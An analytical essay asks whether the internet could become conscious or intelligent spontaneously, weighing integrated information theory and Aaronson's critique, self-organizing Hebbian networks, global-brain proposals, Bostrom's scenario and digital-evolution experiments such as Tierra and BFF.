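Terry Sejnowski, who heads a computational neuroscience laboratory at the Salk Institute, made the best case that the internet resembles a brain. In an essay for Times Higher Education, written when the internet was 37 years old, he noted that it had grown far beyond what its inventors imagined, whereas most engineered systems fail beyond their design limits. He credited this to the internet's ability to regulate itself and find routes as it goes, and thought its growth looked more like biological evolution than engineering.

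Sejnowski also compared how the two are wired. In the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, any two nerve cells have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being directly linked. Distant regions therefore communicate through intermediate areas that serve as hubs, as distant computers do. Some evidence suggests that groups of cells exchange information best when they briefly fire in sync, and he thought this was perhaps similar to how packets travel over the internet. Internet traffic also has a daily rhythm that follows the sun.

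These similarities are real, as far as I can tell, but most of them also apply to an airline network, which has hubs, few direct connections and a daily rhythm. The differences between the internet and a brain seem more important for intelligence.

| | Human cortex | Internet |
|---|---|---|
| Units | About 16 billion nerve cells | Billions of devices |
| Direct links per unit | Thousands | Usually one or two for a user's device |
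| Time for a signal to cross | Tens of milliseconds | A tenth of a second or more |
| Steps a unit can take in that time | A few | Hundreds of millions |
| What happens to signals on the way | Cells combine them with thousands of others | Routers forward the contents unchanged |
| What feedback reports | Among other things, whether an action succeeded | Mainly whether packets arrived |

The delays come mostly from distance. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so it needs at least a tenth of a second to get halfway round the world. That is not long even by a brain's standards, so delay alone doesn't rule out a planetary mind. But a processor running at three billion cycles a second completes 300 million cycles in that time, while a nerve cell fires perhaps a few times before a signal arrives from the other side of the cortex. Each computer therefore does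 nearly all its work without input from distant ones, whereas the regions of a cortex can influence one another almost continuously.

The biggest difference is probably that nerve cells process the information they carry, while routers are meant to deliver the contents of packets unchanged. A nerve cell receives signals from thousands of others and fires or stays silent depending on the combination. Computation on the internet happens mostly in the machines at the ends of the connections, whose owners decide what they do.

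Sejnowski conceded that the internet "answers only the questions we think to ask it". He ended by wondering whether the internet might already be aware of itself and how anyone would find out.

### Koch and his critics

Koch, who told Slate that the internet could be conscious "in principle", agreed that its connections are very different from a brain's. He didn't think this settled the matter, because the internet is very complex by any measure. He imagined it as a newborn baby without survival instincts, and suggested it might feel something like pain if a large power failure cut off part of it. He said he wasn't worried about the possibility.

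Dennett and Carroll both pointed to evolution. Dennett stressed architecture, noting that even a chimpanzee's brain, though deeply similar to ours, lacks some features of the human brain. He asked how likely it was that a network designed for entirely different purposes would happen to have enough of the right features. Carroll instead stressed the lack of a selection process.

For intelligence, I find Carroll's argument stronger than Dennett's. Today's AI models can do a great deal on hardware that looks nothing like a cortex, so an architecture unlike the brain's doesn't rule out intelligence. But those models acquired their abilities through training. The routing system has had neither training nor anything like natural selection, which would be a problem even if its wiring resembled a brain's.

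Pigliucci sided with Carroll in a reply on Science 2.0. He asked why ecosystems wouldn't be conscious too if complexity is all it takes. He also asked which principle Koch meant by "in principle", and suspected that the phrase only meant "I can't think of a reason why not", which reflects the speaker's imagination much more than any fact about the internet. Finally, he challenged Dennett for calling the internet "the right kind of stuff" for a planetary mind. He argued that if the material doesn't matter, there is no right or wrong stuff, and if it does, someone needs to show that silicon would work.

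Pigliucci thinks the material matters. He borrows an analogy from the philosopher John Searle, who points out that a computer can simulate every reaction in photosynthesis without producing sugar, so it might also simulate a mind without producing consciousness. Whether or not the analogy works for consciousness, it doesn't carry over to intelligence, because a chess move that a computer calculates can win a real game, while simulated sugar can't be eaten.

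The objection about ecosystems works well against the view that complexity alone is enough, but Koch's view was narrower. Slate's article also said that a system must be "connected in just the right way". When Wired later asked Koch whether a forest could be conscious, he said it depends on how richly each tree is integrated within itself compared with the interactions between trees, in an interview reprinted in Per Square Mile's *A Neuroscientist’s Radical Theory of How Networks Become Conscious* (2013). He also said that the internet has more transistors than a brain has synapses, but that brain cells stay connected all the time while computers switch rapidly between connections. Whether the internet is more complex than a brain therefore depends, in his view, on how integrated it is.

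### Integrated information theory

"Integrated" has a technical meaning here, from Tononi's integrated information theory. Most neuroscientists who study consciousness start with the brain, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains that Tononi starts with features he takes every experience to have. He then works out what a physical system would need in order to have them. For instance, an experience is one of a huge number of possible experiences, and it is unified, in that nobody sees the left half of a room separately from the right half. Tononi concludes that consciousness is integrated information, which a system has only when the whole has effects on itself that its parts, taken separately, do not. The amount is written Φ (phi). In an example of Koch's, a laptop's hard disk may hold more than a person's lifetime of memories,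 but no photograph on it is linked to any other, so none of that information is integrated.

The full definition of Φ is long and has changed several times. Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, gives a simpler version that preserves the main idea. Divide a system into two parts, A and B. Hold B's present state fixed, set A's at random, and measure how uncertain B's next state becomes, in bits. Call the result EI(A→B), for "effective information", since it measures how much A affects B. Do the same in the other direction and add the two:

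Φ(A,B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A).

Φ is the value of this sum for the division where the two parts affect each other least, after adjusting for the parts' sizes. Without this adjustment, that division would nearly always split off a single component.

In a system of two cells that can each be on or off, Φ depends on how the cells are connected. If each cell copies its own state from one step to the next, randomising one makes no difference to the other, and Φ is 0. If each copies the other's state, randomising either one makes the other's next state completely uncertain. This gives one bit in each direction, so Φ is 2. Both systems have the same number of possible states, but only the second is integrated, because its cells affect each other.

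The theory also holds that when systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Tononi and Koch give an example in which five small circuits, each with a Φ of 0.19, are weakly linked into a larger system with a Φ of 0.03. According to the theory, each small circuit has its own tiny consciousness, but the larger system is not conscious.

Some evidence supports the approach. When researchers send a magnetic pulse into an awake person's cortex, the response spreads widely in a complicated pattern. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, it either stays local or spreads in a simple, uniform way. A score based on how far a computer can compress the recorded response has fallen in every person tested when they lost consciousness. The theory would also explain why losing the cerebellum affects consciousness so little, because the cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely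 independently. But these findings show only that integration goes with consciousness in human brains, and a theory that applies to the internet has to assume that the same holds for everything else.

### What would give the internet a high Φ?

By January 2014 Koch was more cautious. He wrote in Scientific American that whether the internet feels like anything was "completely speculative", though conceivable. A few months later, in a note at the end of their paper, he and Tononi described what it would take for the internet to feel like something.

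Tononi and Koch considered two ways of choosing the internet's basic parts. The first treats each computer as one part. Suppose every computer sends out a signal while it is on, and each becomes more or less likely to be on depending on how many signals it receives. Engineers could in principle arrange the connections so that the whole network had a high Φ. But real computers don't switch on or off in response to how many others are on, and Tononi and Koch write that this is "certainly not the way the Internet works right now".

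If each transistor counts as one part, the prospects are worse. A circuit element in a digital computer usually connects directly to only a few others, while a nerve cell connects to thousands. Tononi and Koch therefore expect that even a single computer would break up into many tiny systems with very low Φ, and that no large integrated system would form across several computers. This is an informed guess, because nobody can calculate Φ for anything as large as a computer. The number of ways to divide a system in two roughly doubles with every part added, so a system with 300 parts already has about 10^90 divisions.

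Supporters of the "global brain" idea have in mind the internet together with its users. Under the theory, this system could be conscious only if its Φ were higher than that of any one person's brain, and the people in it would then stop being conscious individually. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* illustrates this with a workshop whose members communicate so obsessively that the group becomes conscious and they become unconscious zombies. Internet users evidently remain conscious, so the theory implies that they and the network do not currently form a single conscious being.

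Even a high Φ would not make the internet intelligent. Tononi and Koch point out that for any network with feedback, there is another in which signals travel only forwards that gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs over a limited time. The second network usually needs many more parts, and its Φ is zero. If such a network imitated a human brain, it could hold a conversation as well as a person but, according to the theory, would feel nothing.

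Tononi and Koch do suggest a looser link between the two. In simulations, creatures with small artificial brains evolved over 60,000 generations to find their way through mazes, and the better adapted ones had more integrated brains. They attribute this to integrated brains being better at exploiting regularities in their surroundings. But selection for success in the maze produced those brains, so the result is not evidence that integration would produce any ability without such selection.

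### Aaronson's objection and Tononi's reply

Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who had criticised Wolfram, argued in 2014 that it is easy to build a system with an enormous Φ that does nothing interesting. His example is a system that does a standard piece of algebra. It treats n numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and replaces them with the polynomial's values at n different points. The arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, returning to 0 at p, a prime number larger than n, so no number exceeds p − 1.

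With two numbers, a and b, the new values could be a + b and a + 2b. If p is 7 and we start with 3 and 5, the sums are 8 and 13, which become 1 and 6 on a seven-hour clock. If we hold b fixed and choose a at random, the second value is equally likely to be any of the seven numbers, an uncertainty of log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. Holding a fixed and choosing b at random gives the first value the same uncertainty. The total is about 5.6 bits, as much information as the two numbers contain.

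The same thing happens with longer lists if p is large enough. However we divide the list, each part affects the other as much as possible. Every division then ties for the weakest, so Φ has no definite value. Aaronson removed the tie by calculating only half of the values and using each twice, which gave a Φ of (n/2) log₂ p, half of all the information in the system. He found it ironic that he had to make the system less integrated to give it a large, definite Φ. With n around 10^14, which he thought existing computers could manage, the system's Φ would exceed any plausible figure for a human brain.

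Engineers use this calculation to protect data on CDs and DVDs from scratches. Aaronson thinks it absurd to suppose that a large enough version would be more conscious than a person, and adds that it isn't intelligent either.

Aaronson argues that simple logic gates can have a large Φ even if they aren't all connected to each other. They can be wired as an expander, a kind of network in which each element may have only three connections, but any group of elements, unless it is already very large, connects to a noticeably bigger group. Influence therefore spreads quickly through the whole network. He adds that the brain might be an expander, but that some expanders are not brains.

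Tononi sent Aaronson a 14-page reply, which Aaronson quotes and answers in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi mentioned that Aaronson had not used the latest definition of Φ, but he accepted the conclusion and went further. He said that a large expander made of XOR gates, which give a 1 when exactly one of their two inputs is 1, would be conscious, and so would a plain square grid of them. Aaronson estimates that the Φ of such a grid grows with the square root of the number of gates, so a million gates would give a Φ of around a thousand, while a single line of gates would have a tiny Φ however long it was.

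Tononi argued that a theory of consciousness should be tested against established facts about the brain, such as those about the cerebellum and dreamless sleep, and not against intuition, which has often been wrong in science. He also asked Aaronson to consider the experience of staring at a blank wall. It contains a vast number of relations even though it seems empty, because every point is to the left or right of others, above or below them, near or far. Some physical mechanism must account for those relations, and Tononi thinks a grid is the kind that could.

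Aaronson answered that we can test a theory of consciousness only against cases where we already have a firm view, just as we would throw out a thermometer that showed boiling water to be colder than ice. He also accused Tononi of a double standard. If we can't assume that a grid of gates is unconscious, we can't assume that the cerebellum is unconscious either, and the theory gets no credit for predicting that it is. On the blank wall, he replied that a rope also has points to the left and right of one another, yet the theory denies consciousness to a line of gates.

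The accusation of double standards seems to me hard to answer, but it weakens the case for the theory without proving the theory false. The dispute matters less to the question of intelligence, because neither man claims that the grid can do anything clever, even though Tononi defends its consciousness. If someone managed to measure the internet's Φ and found it to be very high, Tononi would have a reason to call the internet conscious, but the high Φ would not enable it to solve a maze.

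## How could a network become intelligent without a designer?

The simulated creatures Tononi and Koch described could find their way through mazes because selection kept the ones that did it best. A network that becomes intelligent without a designer would also need selection, or some other process that makes it better at reaching goals. There are four main suggestions. Programs that copy themselves might evolve. The self-interested parts of a network might adjust their links in a way that makes the whole network learn. Users and computers might come to work as a single problem-solver. Or engineers might build all the pieces of a mind without anyone planning the whole.

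### Selection among replicating programs

In *Natural Induction*, Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024) give the usual requirements for natural selection: things must reproduce, they must differ in ways that their offspring inherit, and some of those differences must affect how well they reproduce. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without help, meets the first requirement. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer, only 376 bytes long, doubled its numbers about every 8.5 seconds at first and reached most of the world's vulnerable computers, some 75,000 of them, within about ten minutes.

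If worms evolved, it would go roughly like this. A few copies contain errors, most of which break the program or make no difference. One error happens to get the worm past a common filter, so copies with it spread further than the rest, and later errors add to the improvement. After many rounds of copying, the worms might do things that nobody wrote into the original.

The internet provides plenty of copying but hardly any useful variation. Computers check the data they receive and store, and they repair, discard or request again whatever fails the check, so nearly every copy is exact. A random change to one of a program's instructions usually makes the program crash. Most new versions of malicious software come from people who edit the code. Some viruses vary automatically by encrypting themselves with a new key each time they copy themselves. This can help them hide, but it can't give them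 new abilities because the program under the encryption still does the same things.

Security software and repairs also cut the process short. Suppose each copy of a worm sends out three more before somebody removes it, and defences stop three-quarters of them. Each copy then leaves 0.75 successors on average. Ten thousand infected machines would produce 7,500 new copies, then 5,625, and so on, for a total of

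10,000 × 0.75 / (1 − 0.75) = 30,000

new copies before the worm died out. If one copy in a million contained a useful improvement, the chance that even one would appear is about 3 per cent. A worm that leaves more than one successor per copy does grow, and so has more chances to improve, but it also attracts attention. Network operators stopped Slammer by blocking its traffic and installing a repair that Microsoft had released six months earlier.

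Defences act as a form of selection because they remove the programs they detect and leave the rest, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. But this favours programs that are good at hiding, not necessarily intelligent ones. Selection favours whatever gets copied most, and a tiny, fast program like Slammer may well spread better than a large, clever one. Selection would favour intelligence only if programs regularly met problems that simpler rivals couldn't solve, and if solving them produced enough extra copies to outweigh the disadvantage of being larger. Programs have evolved surprising abilities in computer experiments, but the experimenters supplied the variation and nobody was trying to remove the programs.

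A worm that could use an AI model to rewrite its code would produce much more useful variants. But most of the intelligence would then come from a model that a company had trained.

Worms might become more capable, but natural selection in the usual sense can't improve the internet as a whole, because there is only one internet and it has no offspring. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) treats Darwinian evolution as one case of a more general process, cumulative selection, and argues that some systems, such as long-lived clonal organisms, adapt without populations or reproduction. A single network might do the same if something in it preserved the changes that worked, as learning does in a brain.

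### Learning by self-interested parts

Natural selection built the brain's machinery for learning, so brains don't show that learning can begin without selection or design. *Global Adaptation in Networks of Selfish Components* (Watson, Mills and Buckley, 2011) describes a way it might. Each part of the model acts only for its own benefit, and the model contains no instruction to learn.

In a simple model, each company in a group chooses between two technical standards, +1 and −1. The number w_ij is positive if companies i and j benefit from choosing the same standard, negative if they benefit from choosing different ones, and larger in magnitude if the choice matters more. Company i's payoff is the sum of w_ij s_i s_j over all the other companies j, where s_i and s_j are the two companies' choices. Each company switches whenever switching would raise its payoff. Eventually no company can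 gain by switching alone, but the group may be much worse off than it would be if several companies switched at once.

Now suppose that companies can also slowly change their links. If i and j have made the same choice, s_i s_j is +1, and raising w_ij increases both their payoffs. If they have chosen differently, s_i s_j is −1, and lowering w_ij does so. A company that looks only to its own immediate payoff will therefore change each link by

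d s_i s_j,

where d is a small positive number, the learning rate. This is Hebb's rule, which the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed for nerve cells in 1949 and which people often summarise as "neurons that fire together wire together". The companies don't intend to follow it, but they follow it all the same.

The effect on the whole network is easiest to see with a quantity that the physicist John Hopfield introduced for networks of this kind, called the energy:

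E = −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j.

The sum runs over every i and j, so it counts each pair twice, and the factor of one half corrects for that. E is minus half the sum of all the companies' payoffs, so a lower E means a higher total payoff. When the links work equally in both directions, each switch that benefits one company lowers E, and E keeps falling until it reaches a local minimum, where no single switch can lower it further.

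Suppose three nodes are in the state (+1, +1, −1), with d = 0.1. Nodes 1 and 2 agree, so their link rises by 0.1. Node 3 disagrees with both, so its two links fall by 0.1. Each of these three changes lowers the energy of the present state by 0.1, for a total of 0.3. The energy of the mirror image, (−1, −1, +1), also falls by 0.3 because the same nodes agree. The energy of each of the other six states rises by 0.1. The network is therefore more likely to return to its present state from a nearby starting point, which is a simple kind of memory.

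On its own, such a memory would be a handicap, because the network would deepen whichever valley it reached first. Watson and his co-authors therefore periodically set every choice at random and let the network settle again, while the links kept their slowly accumulating changes. The links then recorded what many different valleys had in common. Better arrangements also tend to have wider valleys in networks like these, so the network reached them more often and strengthened them more.

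One simulation had 100 agents in 20 groups of five. All the links were positive, so the agents would do best if all 100 made the same choice. But links within a group had a strength of 1, and links between groups only 0.01. An agent whose four neighbours agreed with it would keep its choice whatever the other 95 did, because their combined pull was at most 0.95. Each group could get stuck on either choice, so there were 2^20 (about a million) stable arrangements, and only the two in which all the groups matched were the best.

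With fixed links, the network settled into one of the best arrangements in only 0.08 per cent of attempts. After the agents had adjusted their links over 150 attempts, it did so in 95.8 per cent. Adjusting the links also cut the average number of attempts needed to first find a best arrangement from 1,009.8 to 75.9, so the links did more than record successes. Groups matched slightly more often than chance in the ordinary arrangements. The links came to reflect this regularity and extended it to an arrangement the network had not yet visited.

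Watson and colleagues ran a second simulation with 120 agents. Each agent had about eight links, randomly positive or negative, and no arrangement could satisfy all of them. The most common result after learning was better than 99.56 per cent of the results before learning. In both simulations they measured payoffs with the original links, so the agents had not improved their results just by redefining the problem.

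These results are impressive for agents that have no interest in the group, but they depend on some favourable assumptions. The simulations used symmetric links, where two agents affect each other equally. Links between predators and prey are not symmetric, and networks of such links can cycle without ever settling. The best arrangement for the group may then be unstable, in which case no amount of adjustment will keep the agents in it. Weber, Guckelsberger and Froese (2025) also explain in *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks* that, depending on the starting links and the learning rate, which sets how fast the links change, the network may end up in a state that was not originally the best one.

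The model also provides a little evidence about the effect of network size. Earlier studies used between 10 and 400 nodes. Weber, Koch and Froese (2022), in *Scaling up the self-optimization model by means of on-the-fly computation of weights*, found a faster way to do the calculations and ran the model with 10,000 nodes. They hoped this would allow them to see new phenomena that might emerge in large networks, but in this first test the large network behaved much like the small ones.

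### Learning in springs

Watson's agents still have something to maximise, and a critic could say that this is where the design comes in. Watson, Buckley and colleagues later removed the agents. Their 2024 simulation consists of weights joined by springs that are slightly plastic, as real springs are. A spring's natural length slowly increases while it is stretched and decreases while it is compressed, at a rate proportional to the difference between its present and natural lengths. Occasional shocks throw the weights into new positions.

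The springs pull against each other, so the weights usually come to rest with some springs still under strain. The less strain remains, the lower the energy. The positions of the weights correspond to the companies' choices, and the lengths of the springs correspond to the links between companies. Buckley and his co-authors call the process natural induction, because the springs form something like a general rule from particular cases.

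The researchers simulated 300 weights, with half of all the possible pairs joined by springs, and ran the simulation ten times. To test whether the system had found better arrangements, they let each final arrangement settle again with the original springs. In eight of the ten runs, its energy was more than three standard deviations below the average for springs that had never changed, and the median was 3.4 below. The researchers used the logarithms of the energies, which fit a bell curve better. If they follow one, only about one ordinary attempt in 3,000 would do as well as the median run. In another version, a separate set of springs that couldn't deform represented a problem outside the learning system, which was to split a network into two groups so as to cut as many of the links between its members as possible. This problem is hard for computers in general. Eight of ten runs beat the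 average by more than four standard deviations.

Buckley and colleagues conclude that natural selection is not the only possible source of adaptation in nature. *Evolution by natural induction* (Watson, Levin and Lewens, 2025) has since presented natural induction as a second mechanism of evolutionary adaptation. The simulations support the claim that a system can get better at solving a problem without selection, reward or a designer, at least if "problem" means a set of constraints. They don't show how often this happens in nature, and the researchers don't claim that the right conditions are common.

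The springs are also far from intelligent. They learn which pairs of positions go together, and they succeed because the test problems consist entirely of constraints between pairs. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that problems the method cannot solve are easy to construct. The learning springs were also attached to every variable in the problem. The researchers have not yet studied problems with hidden parts, like a maze that a rat mostly can't see. Most importantly, the system gets better at one problem, which is far from reaching goals in many different situations.

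The internet meets some of the conditions for this kind of learning. The operators of its separate networks are the most natural candidates for the self-interested parts.

| What the model needs | What network operators do |
|---|---|
| Parts change their behaviour and links for their own gain | They choose routes and contracts largely to save money |
| Behaviour changes much faster than links | Routes can change in seconds or minutes, contracts usually over months or years |
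| There are several stable arrangements | Some combinations of routing policies have more than one |
| Disturbances move the whole system between them | A broken cable usually affects only part of the network |
| Links affect both sides equally | A small customer usually needs its provider more than the provider needs it |

The first two conditions hold fairly well, so some learning of this kind may well be happening already. But the network would only be learning to carry traffic more efficiently.

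Social media are another possible case. People often follow accounts they agree with and drop those they don't, which is close to Hebb's rule. According to the model, this could help a population settle into arrangements with less conflict between connected people. But a population can also become very good at agreeing on something false.

### Users and network as one problem-solver

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, hypothesises that humanity and the technology that connects it are becoming a single adaptive system, a "global brain" with the internet as its nervous system. No one in such a system has to understand a whole problem, because each person or program does the part it can and passes the problem on. A doctor who is puzzled by a scan might send it to a colleague abroad, who recognises part of the pattern, and a search engine might then find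 a paper that explains the rest.

For this to improve over time, the network needs a record of which connections were useful. Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen built a small example in the mid-1990s, a web of 150 common English nouns with one page for each word and links that began at random. Each page showed its strongest links first, and visitors clicked on whichever word seemed most closely related to the current one. When somebody went from page A to page B, the program strengthened the link from A to B and, by a smaller amount, the link back from B to A. If the visitor then went on to C, it also strengthened a direct link from A to C, so the web gained shortcuts that nobody had yet used.

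After a few thousand clicks, the links made sense. The page for "knowledge", for example, had gained strong links to "education" and "experience". No single visitor had organised the web, but it now stored associations that a newcomer or a program could use.

The experiment shows that many people's choices can organise a network without central control. But every visitor already knew that knowledge is related to education, so the network collected what its users knew and did not solve a problem that they couldn't. The organisation wasn't fully spontaneous either, since Bollen and Heylighen wrote the learning rules. Links on the actual Web don't follow such rules. An author writes a link, and it stays the same however many people follow it. Only separate programs, such as recommendation systems, learn from the clicks.

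Gershenson, Mayer-Kress and colleagues, in *Time-Scales, Meaning, and Availability of Information in a Global Brain*, compared the internet of the early 2000s to an infant's brain because it couldn't easily separate useful information from noise. They expected people and computers to organise the world's information together, since each is good at things the other does badly. They also repeated an older suggestion that about 10^10 connected elements might be a critical number for both brains and a global brain. Koch's figure of 10 billion computers in 2013 would have met that number, but nobody reported a sudden change. This is only weak evidence against the number, because Gershenson and his co-authors allowed the threshold to vary by a factor of ten or so and thought the speed of communication mattered too, which makes the prediction difficult to test.

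Whether the network and its users already count as intelligent depends partly on how strict the definition is. Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *Cognitive Development of the Web*, treat people, computers and web pages as one system. They define cognition as selecting which events are relevant and which action to take in response, in a way that depends on the system's own state. By this definition, a thermostat is a very simple cognitive agent, but a pocket calculator isn't. The internet and its users would easily meet a definition that includes thermostats, so meeting it is little evidence that they are intelligent.

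A better test is whether the whole can reach goals that its members could not reach separately. Sometimes it can. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers posted a difficult problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. A few dozen people exchanged ideas in the comments and found a new proof within weeks. Veitas and Weinbaum suggest that such groups can do well because members with different points of view can together handle more of the situations they face than any one of them could alone.

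If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and make mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all copy their answer from one web page that has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time. The internet makes it easier to gather many opinions, but those opinions may not be independent, because it also makes it easier for everyone to read the same page.

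Today's internet comes closer to a global brain than to any of the other proposals, and a global brain would count as spontaneous intelligence. But people still supply most of the intelligence and nearly all of the goals. Gowers chose the problem, and his collaborators understood the mathematics. Users also have conflicting aims, and some of what they produce together is harmful. Gershenson and colleagues compare spam and terrorist networks to migraines and epilepsy, which also arise from many cells acting together. If all the users went to sleep at once, the system would keep very little of its general problem-solving ability beyond that of any AI models left running.

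### Building a mind in pieces

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that machine intelligence need not arise by pure chance, even if nobody sets out to build it. He is answering the objection that it is hard enough to build on purpose, so it would be incredible if it arose by accident. Many people might spend years improving search engines, data formats, autonomous programs and the rules for how those programs interact, and their work could eventually provide the basis for a more unified intelligence on the Web. He finds it at least conceivable that such a system would have everything it needed except one crucial ingredient, and would become superintelligent when somebody added it.

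Small improvements to the parts of a network can suddenly make the whole much more capable. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each carried out by a different program, and fails if any step fails. If every program works 90 per cent of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). If every program improves to 99 per cent, the success rate rises to about 82 per cent. Engineers working on each program would see a modest improvement, but someone who looked only at the whole task would see the network go from nearly useless to fairly reliable. Adding a missing part can have an even larger effect. If no program can do step 12, the task always fails until someone writes one that can.

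A common language for programs would be one such part. Gershenson and colleagues hoped it would come from the Semantic Web, a project to label the text on web pages so that software could recognise, for instance, a person's name or profession. They warned that it would not catch on if labelling took too much effort. Many websites now include some labels, but AI models can also extract names and professions from ordinary text. So this part came largely from a few companies that trained large models, rather than from millions of web authors as people once expected.

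The way people already use the internet supports this process far more than the other three. Companies pay engineers to make the internet's programs more capable and to connect them, and they copy whatever works. This is also selection, but people who understand the problem create the variants, so a much larger share are improvements. AI agents that pass tasks to each other are the most obvious current example.

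Whether the result would be spontaneous depends on what the last ingredient is and why somebody adds it. If it is a program that is already intelligent, the network only supplies more computers and data. If a company connects the parts because it wants an intelligent system, the company has designed that system, even if it wrote few of the parts. Bostrom says that his scenario merges with the ordinary route to artificial intelligence, in which people build it deliberately.

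One version does meet the definition. An engineer might release a new format for passing tasks between programs, intending only to save her company money. If thousands of existing programs could then combine their abilities to reach goals in situations their developers had never considered, the network would have become more intelligent without anyone designing or training it as a whole for that purpose. This would be spontaneous in the same limited sense as a traffic jam, which nobody plans although every driver is steering. It would also depend on decades of deliberate engineering, so it would not support the idea that a network can become intelligent just by growing.

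## What has arisen unprompted in computer experiments?

Programs on the internet hardly evolve, so to watch software evolve, researchers have built simulated computers that make occasional errors, often with programming languages that tolerate them. These experiments are the most direct evidence of what software can become when nobody specifies the outcome, though the experimenters always supply something.

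### Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the biologist Thomas Ray (1991) described Tierra, the best-known of these simulated computers. He wrote its first program, the "ancestor", by hand. It had 80 instructions and did nothing except find its own beginning and end, reserve a block of memory and copy itself there. He also designed the language so that a changed program would often still run. The language had only 32 instructions, and a program jumped to another piece of code by searching nearby for a matching pattern of markers instead of using an exact address.

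Tierra flipped bits at random and made occasional copying errors. Its memory held 60,000 instructions, and once it was 80 per cent full, a routine began deleting programs to make room. One ancestor filled that space with about 375 copies. A program could write only to its own block and its offspring's, but it could read and run neighbouring programs' code.

Parasites could arise because programs were allowed to run each other's code. In one case, a single flipped bit turned a marker in the middle of the ancestor into the marker for its end. The mutant measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, which left out the copying routine. Its offspring could not reproduce alone, but when they searched for a copying routine, they found a neighbour's and ran it. They outcompeted their hosts because they were shorter.

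Programs of 79 instructions then appeared that resisted the parasites. Later, a 51-instruction parasite appeared that evaded this resistance. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, captured the processor of any parasite that used their copying routine and made it copy them instead. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. Their descendants included 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only beside similar programs, and finally 27-instruction "cheaters" that settled between two of these programs and captured the processor as it passed from one to the other.

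The new abilities arose from programs competing with one another. Ray supplied only replication, mutation, scarcity and a programming language that tolerated mutation. All of the abilities, however, were ways of getting copied, and many also made the programs smaller. Messenger, a University of Delaware publication, reported that the smallest creature had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

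### Tierra on the internet

Ray then tried on the internet almost exactly what this report's question describes, except that he started with a replicator. Ray (1995), in *A PROPOSAL TO CREATE A NETWORK-WIDE BIODIVERSITY RESERVE FOR DIGITAL ORGANISMS*, hoped to set off a digital counterpart of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms early in animal history. Ray (1996), in *Provoking a Spontaneous Complexity Increase*, planned to have thousands of people run the software so that programs could move freely among their computers. About 150 machines took part, according to the journalist Sandra Blakeslee in *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment*. Each machine ran the programs inside a simulated computer, which kept them contained.

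The ancestor for Network Tierra was more elaborate. Some of its threads (parts of a program that run side by side) copied the code. Others compared the speed and crowding of different machines and chose where to send the offspring. Ray counted threads that ran different code as different types of cell, so this ancestor had two types.

The part of the programs that chose destinations decayed, and the programs that took over sent themselves or their offspring to machines at random. This happened even though choosing destinations well should have been a large advantage. The software went to sleep whenever somebody touched the keyboard, and a program sent to a sleeping machine was lost. In one test, 37 per cent of about half a million readings came from sleeping machines. One possible explanation is that a program could compare only a few machines in its lifetime, so the information wasn't worth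 gathering.

*Non-functional Sensory System* (Ray, 1998) describes a typical survivor that had lost its genes for sensing and for forming different cell types. It had 256 copying threads, the most the software allowed, and used only 125 of the 4,352 bytes in its genome.

In some later runs, by contrast, Ray reported in *Evolution of Complexity* that the sensing threads had divided their work between two groups, which raised the number of cell types from two to three. He took this as a first sign that the network could produce the kind of increase he wanted. The gain in organisation is real but very small for a project that aimed at a Cambrian explosion, and it improved a sense that Ray had written himself. He had expected the programs to become good at finding their way around the network, but thought they were much less likely to learn to recognise images or control robots, since they would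 never encounter the relevant information.

### Replicators from random bytes

Tierra couldn't show whether a replicator would appear by itself, because it began with one. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues began with random bytes in *Computational Life* (2024). Their "soup" held 131,072 (2^17) programs of 64 bytes each. The language, BFF, has ten instructions, which move two pointers, add or subtract 1, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, and repeat a loop. The other byte values do nothing when executed.

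In each round, or epoch, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result for up to 8,192 steps and split it back into two programs. Instructions and data share the same memory, so a running program can overwrite itself and its partner. The researchers set no goal, rewarded nothing and deleted nothing. Random mutations changed a few bytes, at a rate of 0.024 per cent.

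The soup looked like noise at first, but in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, copies of a self-replicating program took over within 16,000 epochs. The researchers detected these takeovers by compressing the whole soup, since many copies of one program compress far better than random bytes. A typical replicator was a short loop that copied one byte to the neighbouring program, moved the pointers and started again.

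Replicators present from the start probably explain very few of the 400 takeovers. The researchers ran another 1,000 soups for only 128 epochs, and a takeover occurred in three. When they planted a hand-written replicator, it took over within 128 epochs 22 per cent of the time. If natural replicators do about as well as the planted one, three takeovers imply that roughly 14 of the 1,000 soups had a replicator at or near the start. Mutation wasn't necessary either, since about half the runs with no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings had a takeover. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and one another.

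A follow-up from the same Google team has weakened that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a test that detects a replicator as soon as it appears, whether or not it spreads. This let them compare the soup with generating random programs and testing each one.

| Source of the programs | Average number tested before a replicator appeared |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
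| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes in the proportions that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Half instructions, half inactive bytes | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the two pointers exactly one program apart. The paper calls the last method about 25 times as efficient as the soup, but its own program counts give a factor of about 53.

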